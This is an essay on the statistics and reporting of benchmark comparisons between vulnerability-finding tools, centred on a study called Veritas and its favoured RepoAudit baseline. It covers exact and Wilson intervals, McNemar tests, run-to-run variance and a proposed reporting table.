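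Veritas also has a commercial tie. Three of its five authors are affiliated with the company BynarIO, and the study's industrial partner owns the code for the Slicer and the Validator. Zheng and colleagues shared the annotations, the Slicer's outputs and Discover's prompts for review, but withheld that code pending the partner's clearance for release. Outsiders can therefore check how the team described the known bugs, but cannot rerun the Validator, whose verdicts determine Veritas's false-positive count.

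## What a favoured baseline's defeat shows, and how to report it

Researchers sometimes help a baseline on purpose, so that beating it is stronger evidence for their own tool. In the Veritas study, RepoAudit received the files on each bug's path and found 6 of the 20 bugs, while Veritas searched whole binaries and found 18. Schloegel and colleagues found a similar choice in a fuzzing paper they reviewed, where an existing fuzzer got more computing resources than the new one. They listed it as an unequal allocation but called it benign.

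### The argument and its premises

The reasoning behind such a comparison has two premises:

1. The favoured run does at least as well as an ordinary run of the same baseline would.
2. The new tool does better than the favoured run.

The new tool therefore also does better than the baseline in ordinary use. If F is the baseline's recall with help, O its recall in ordinary use and N the new tool's recall, then F ≥ O and N > F together imply N > O. Nobody then has to measure O, which can take a lot of work. In RepoAudit's evaluation, an ordinary run of the baseline would have to cover every source file in each project.

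If the gap is wide, the conclusion can be true even when the first premise is false. Even if the file list somehow made RepoAudit find fewer bugs, an unrestricted run would still have to find 12 more to match Veritas.

### Help that lowers the score

Giving two fuzzers the same valid starting file can help one and hinder the other, although people usually regard such a file as an advantage because many programs reject an invalid one almost at once. Klees and colleagues fuzzed the video software FFmpeg for 24 hours with AFL and with AFLNaive, which is AFL without its coverage feedback. When they started from a valid video instead of an empty file, the median number of crashing inputs fell from 382.5 to 102 for AFL and rose from 0 to 5,000 for AFLNaive. These are counts of crashing inputs, so the effect on distinct bugs may be smaller.

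Hints usually help language models find vulnerabilities. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find one known vulnerability in each of four WordPress plugins. They used five prompts, two of which named the type of vulnerability, and ran every combination three times. Those two prompts did better overall than the general ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had its best results with them. MiniMax M2.5 did worst with the more detailed of the two, but this could be chance, because each model ran each prompt only 12 times.

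A file limit can also lower the score, as it probably did for BugScope. If it lowered RepoAudit's score by the same 45 percentage points, an ordinary run would have found about 15 of the 20 bugs, and Veritas's lead would shrink to three bugs. That estimate is pessimistic, because RepoAudit had every file on the path, but it shows that the first premise needs separate evidence.

### Help in one setting and a handicap in another

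The first premise is about the whole configuration, so one favourable setting does not establish it. In the Veritas study, AFL++ had sanitizers and seed files but only eight hours. Codex and Claude Code had source code and permission to build it, but a two-hour cap. Any of these runs did better than an ordinary one only if the favourable settings helped more than the time limit hurt.

Researchers can sometimes show that a handicap did no harm, as with the Claude Code runs that probably ended before the cap. No such evidence exists for AFL++, and its score could be above or below what an ordinary user would get.

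Even when both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the baseline and type of bug tested. RepoAudit's defeat is evidence that Veritas is better than RepoAudit at finding out-of-bounds bugs, but not that Veritas's approach is better in general.

A baseline's defeat also does not show which part of the new tool made it better. Schloegel and colleagues tested this with DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose how to alter its inputs. They replaced the algorithm's choices with random ones and found no statistically significant difference. DARWIN's advantage over older fuzzers may therefore have come from something else in its code.

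### When the favoured baseline wins or ties

If the first premise holds, the three possible results support different conclusions.

| Result | What follows about an ordinary run of the baseline |
|---|---|
| The new tool beats the favoured baseline | It would do worse than the new tool |
| They tie | It would do no better than the new tool, but might do as well |
| The favoured baseline wins | It might do better or worse than the new tool |

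The matio library is an example of the last row. RepoAudit found all five of the library's bugs and Veritas found three. Without the list of files, RepoAudit might still have found all five, or none, so the result is not evidence that a maintainer of matio would be better off with RepoAudit.

Two baselines that received different help can't be ranked against each other either. RepoAudit found 6 bugs with a list of files, and CC-binary-skill found 5 with a custom skill for out-of-bounds bugs. Each might find fewer without its help, and we don't know how many fewer, so either could outperform the other in ordinary use.

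The argument can rank two baselines only when the one with less help wins. Claude Code searched whole repositories and found 7 bugs, one more than RepoAudit. That lead could easily be chance, so the second premise fails. A lead too large to be chance would show that Claude Code beats an ordinary RepoAudit run.

### How much 20 bugs can establish

The second premise is about the tools' underlying ability, while a study measures only how they performed on particular bugs in particular runs. A confidence interval gives a range of underlying recalls compatible with the result. Schloegel and colleagues found that 73% of fuzzing papers reported no measure of uncertainty.

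The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, comes directly from the probabilities of finding each number of bugs. For Veritas, the lower limit is the recall at which a tool would have a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or more of 20 bugs. The upper limit is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or fewer. For a tool that found nothing, the upper limit r solves (1 − r)^20 = 0.025, which gives 17%. (A one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% on one side, is 14%.)

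| Bugs found, of 20 | Tools | Recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infer, Semgrep, cwe_checker | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 2 | AFL++ | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 5 | Codex, CC-source-skill, CC-binary-skill | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| 6 | RepoAudit | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| 7 | Claude Code | 35% | 15% to 59% |
| 18 | Veritas | 90% | 68% to 99% |

Veritas's interval lies above all the others. The intervals of the baselines all overlap, even those for 0 and 7 bugs.

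The usual formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, does not work here. It would put Veritas's recall between 77% and 103%, and it would give the tools that found nothing an interval from 0% to 0%, as if their failure were certain. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars for language-model tests, shows that this formula is unreliable on small benchmarks and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for tests with 15 to 100 items. For Veritas, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. The exact interval is slightly wider and so more cautious.

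All these methods treat the bugs as a random sample, but the benchmark includes only bugs that met strict conditions. The intervals therefore apply at best to other bugs that meet the same conditions.

### Comparing two tools bug by bug

Overlapping intervals do not mean that two tools are equally good. Because both tools were tested on the same bugs, McNemar's test can compare them directly. It ignores bugs that both tools found or both missed, and checks whether the remaining bugs are split more unevenly than chance would explain.

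The results for each project show that RepoAudit found every bug in matio and Veritas found every bug outside it.

| | RepoAudit found it | RepoAudit missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Veritas found it | 4 | 14 |
| Veritas missed it | 2 | 0 |

The tools disagreed on 16 bugs. If they were equally good, each of these bugs would be as likely to go to one tool as to the other, like 16 tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, is:

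p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2^16 ≈ 0.004

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two heads. A result this uneven would be rare if the tools were equal, so the second premise is well supported for these two tools. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a less cautious variant called mid-p, which gives about 0.002.

The size of a difference can be uncertain even when the p-value is small. Veritas's recall is 60 percentage points higher than RepoAudit's, but the Bonett-Price confidence interval for paired yes-or-no results runs from 24 to 85 points.

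For RepoAudit and Claude Code, the split is 4 bugs to 5, which is as even as nine bugs allow, so p = 1. This is not evidence that the two are equally good, because by the same method RepoAudit's recall in this set-up could be anywhere from 34 points below Claude Code's to 25 points above it. The intervals for Claude Code and Semgrep overlap slightly, but Claude Code found every bug that Semgrep found and seven more, which gives p = 0.016.

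Veritas has nine baselines, and Schloegel and colleagues warn that running many comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. A simple and strict correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The largest of the nine p-values, RepoAudit's, would rise to about 0.04, still under the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Bugs from the same project

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the bugs are independent. Bugs in one project often share code, file formats and programming habits, so a tool that finds one may be more likely to find another. Five of the 20 bugs are in matio, including both of the bugs that only RepoAudit found.

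A stricter test counts projects instead of bugs. Veritas did better than RepoAudit in eight projects, RepoAudit did better in one, and they tied in faad2. If the tools were equally good, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would be about 0.04. This result still favours Veritas, but it is much weaker evidence than 0.004 and would not be significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

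In the web study by Neef and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 38 of 60 runs (63%), but those runs covered only four bugs, one of which no model ever found. The study ran five prompts three times each on every bug. If the runs had covered 60 different bugs, the Wilson interval would be about 51% to 74%. With only four bugs, the runs can give a good estimate of Claude's success on those bugs but little evidence of how it would do on others.

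### How much agents vary between runs

The Veritas study reports one result for each tool, but an agent can do better or worse on a second attempt. The web study did three repeats of 20 runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 11, 14 and 13 runs, MiniMax M2.5 in 10, 7 and 12, and Qwen 3.5 in 7 each time.

A tool can succeed on a similar number of bugs in two runs without succeeding on the same ones. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested a system of language-model agents that tries to reproduce known bugs in the Linux kernel. Its best-studied configuration succeeded on 56 of 100 bugs in one run and 52 in the next. It succeeded on 45 bugs both times, but the outcome differed on 18, with 11 reproduced only in the first run and 7 only in the second. McNemar's test correctly finds no significant difference between the runs (p = 0.48), but a list of the bugs that each run "alone" reproduced would wrongly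 suggest a difference in skill.

The effect can be much larger. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) ran tools that check agent skills for security problems three times on the same data. The F1 scores were mostly stable, with standard deviations below 0.02 in 23 of 28 settings, but two tools changed their verdicts on 57.4% and 64.3% of the skills in one dataset.

Keeping part of the process fixed can reduce the variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents an auditor for AI agents, reports 7 or 8 confirmed vulnerabilities in each of five runs on the coding agent Aider. The researchers built the map of the program once and reused it each time, so those runs measure only the variation in the later steps. Veritas also gives its model a fixed set of paths, which may make its results more consistent than those of an agent that explores freely, though only repeated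 runs could confirm this.

A rough check is to count how many more bugs RepoAudit would have to find by luck before the difference stopped being significant at the 0.05 level. If it found four more of the bugs it missed and Veritas's result stayed the same, the split would be 10 to 2 and p would be 0.04. With five more, the split would be 9 to 2 and p would be 0.07. MiniMax's score changed by five out of 20 between two repeats, so a change that large is possible. Even then, Veritas would have found 18 bugs to RepoAudit's 11.

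If researchers run each tool several times, they should average its results on each bug before comparing the tools across bugs or projects. They should not enter three runs on 20 bugs into McNemar's test as 60 bugs. If every run gave the same result, a 14-to-2 split would become 42 to 6, and the p-value would be much smaller even though no new bugs had been tested.

### Three meanings of "upper bound"

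In the first version of their study, Zheng and colleagues describe RepoAudit's run as an upper-bound configuration and the two hours given to Codex and Claude Code as an upper-bound budget. The first phrase refers to how well a tool could perform, the second to how long a tool may run, and neither to the upper bound of a confidence interval.

| Meaning | What it limits | RepoAudit | Claude Code |
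|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound run | Ordinary performance on the same bugs | 6 of 20, if the help did no harm | None |
| Budget cap | Time or money per run | None stated | 2 hours |
| Upper confidence limit | Recall on similar bugs in the same set-up | 54% | 59% |

The first two can have opposite implications for a score. An upper-bound run should score at least as high as any ordinary run, but a budget cap that cuts a run short can reduce its score, so a longer run might exceed it. A reader who takes "upper-bound budget" to mean that Claude Code got its best possible chance would be mistaken, because a cap can lower the score.

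RepoAudit's 6 of 20 and its limit of 54%, or about 11 of 20, are compatible because they apply to different conditions. The 6 of 20 concerns the same bugs without the file list, while the 54% limit keeps the file list and allows for chance in which bugs the benchmark included.

The same run can also give a lower bound. In an appendix to the first version, Zheng and colleagues describe RepoAudit's cost as a lower bound on what it would need to find the bugs, because RepoAudit searched only the relevant files. A study can avoid this confusion by using the terms "upper-bound run", "budget cap" and "upper confidence limit" for one thing each.

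### A reporting scheme

A study could give readers most of what they need in a table with one row per tool, including the new one. The ten columns are listed down the side here, with RepoAudit's entry from the Veritas study beside them.

| Column | What to record | RepoAudit's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Source code, binary or instrumented build | Source code |
| Information | Facts about the project or the bug | The files on each bug's path, between one and five per commit |
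| Configuration | Version, rules, prompts, seeds and model | GPT-5.4, exact model version not stated |
| Scope | Where the search starts, what the tool may read and which reports count | Files on the path; unclear whether it could read others |
| Cap | Most time, money or computing power allowed | None stated |
| Actual spend | Average and range | About $11 and 2.2 hours per commit on average |
| End of run | Tool, agent, timer or fault, with a count of each | Not stated; probably the tool, on finishing its list of work |
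| Number of runs | And whether the score is an average, a best run or a pooled total | One result reported |
| Unsupported cases | Failed builds, missing checks and how they were scored | None reported, but the tool's design targets other types of bug |
| Whom each choice helps | The tool, its rival or unclear | Source code and the file list help RepoAudit; the type of bug helps Veritas; a reading limit would hurt RepoAudit |

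The last column makes researchers look for handicaps as well as help. A row that lists only advantages for the baseline supports the first premise. RepoAudit's row lists advantages for both sides, so its score is an upper bound only if any reading limit did little harm. RepoAudit's poor fit with the type of bug does not affect the premise, since it would be the same in an ordinary run.

#### An ordinary run beside the favoured one

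Researchers should also do an ordinary run of every baseline they describe as favoured, on at least a sample of the benchmark. The sample should include some bugs that the favoured run found and some that it missed. Any bugs in the first group that the ordinary run misses show how much the help contributed. If the ordinary run finds any bugs in the second group, the favoured run was not an upper bound.

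For RepoAudit, faad2 would be suitable from the first group and ezxml from the second. RepoAudit's 14 file-scoped runs cost about $160 for 38 files, or roughly $4 per file. At that rate, an ordinary run on a project with 50 source files would cost about $210, so a sample of two or three small projects is affordable even with repeats.

#### A label wherever the number appears

Readers often take a number from a chart or table without reading how the researchers obtained it. The text of the Veritas study calls RepoAudit's setting favourable, but the results table lists RepoAudit's 30% recall next to Claude Code's 35% without labelling the setting. Someone who copies that row into another paper could present it as RepoAudit's normal performance. Writing "RepoAudit (file-scoped)" in the heading would prevent this.

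The main results sentence should contain the set-up, the uncertainty and the paired comparison. For example:

> Veritas found 18 of 20 out-of-bounds bugs from 10 projects, working from stripped binaries (95% interval 68% to 99%). RepoAudit found 6 of the 20 in a favourable run on source code from the files on each bug's path (95% interval 12% to 54%). Veritas alone found 14 bugs and RepoAudit alone found 2 (exact McNemar test, p = 0.004). The comparison uses one reported result per tool.

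Even an abstract has room to report that Veritas found 18 of 20 bugs and that RepoAudit found 6 when given the relevant files. Writing only "RepoAudit has a recall of 30%" would leave out that it was given those files, which readers need to know to interpret the number.

### Existing checklists

Several published checklists cover parts of this scheme in more detail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether a task tests the intended ability (task validity), whether the score reflects real success (outcome validity), and reporting. The researchers applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found problems that could make an agent's measured performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

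In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine common pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present.

Two of these pitfalls affect the columns of the table. The first is an ambiguous model name, since a provider can update a model without renaming it. Evertz and colleagues recommend giving the exact version or the date of access and, for open models, also the level of quantization, which is how coarsely the model's numbers are rounded to save memory. The second is context truncation, where software cuts off any input that exceeds the model's limit. About 49% of the vulnerable functions they examined were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit for older models. Current agents can take in far more, but the scope column should still record what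 the model received, because a tool with access to a whole file may pass only part of it to the model.

Schloegel and colleagues maintain a fuzzing checklist based on their own recommendations. These three lists cover benchmarks, language-model research and fuzzing separately, so a study that compares agents with older tools still has to work out which side each difference between them favours.

### Cost and length

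Repeated runs and ordinary runs cost money that a small research group may not have. At the Veritas study's average costs, two more runs of RepoAudit, Codex and Claude Code on all 14 commits would cost about $1,700, and two more runs of Veritas's Discover stage about $1,600. Both sums are modest compared with the more than 40 person-days that went into building the benchmark. Repeating the full validation would cost far more, but repeating Discover alone would show whether Veritas keeps proposing the same bugs.

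Some tools also need no repeat runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a tool that looks for endless loops in AI agents using static analysis, then filters the results with a language model. In three runs, the static stage produced the same 340 candidates, while the model's filtered lists contained 68, 64 and 60 true positives. Once researchers have confirmed that a static analyser gives the same output twice, they can therefore usually run it once and use the time saved for more runs of agents and fuzzers.

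The first repeat may also be the most informative. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the first run reproduced 56 bugs, and the second brought the total to 63. A third attempt at the remaining failures added one more bug, and later attempts added none. A report should always label the total of 64 as pooled when it appears beside a baseline's single run, because eight of those bugs came from repeat attempts.

A group that can't afford any repeats can still report the number of runs, the intervals and the paired test, since none of these requires extra runs. It should avoid claims that depend on small differences between tools, such as the ranking of RepoAudit, Codex and Claude Code.

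Length is a smaller problem. Conference papers have page limits, and a table with ten columns for ten tools is large, but most of the table can go in an appendix. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning methods, answers the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in a two-paragraph appendix. That appendix also includes the study's main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers. Only the results sentence and the labels, which can be as short as "file-scoped", have to be in the main text.
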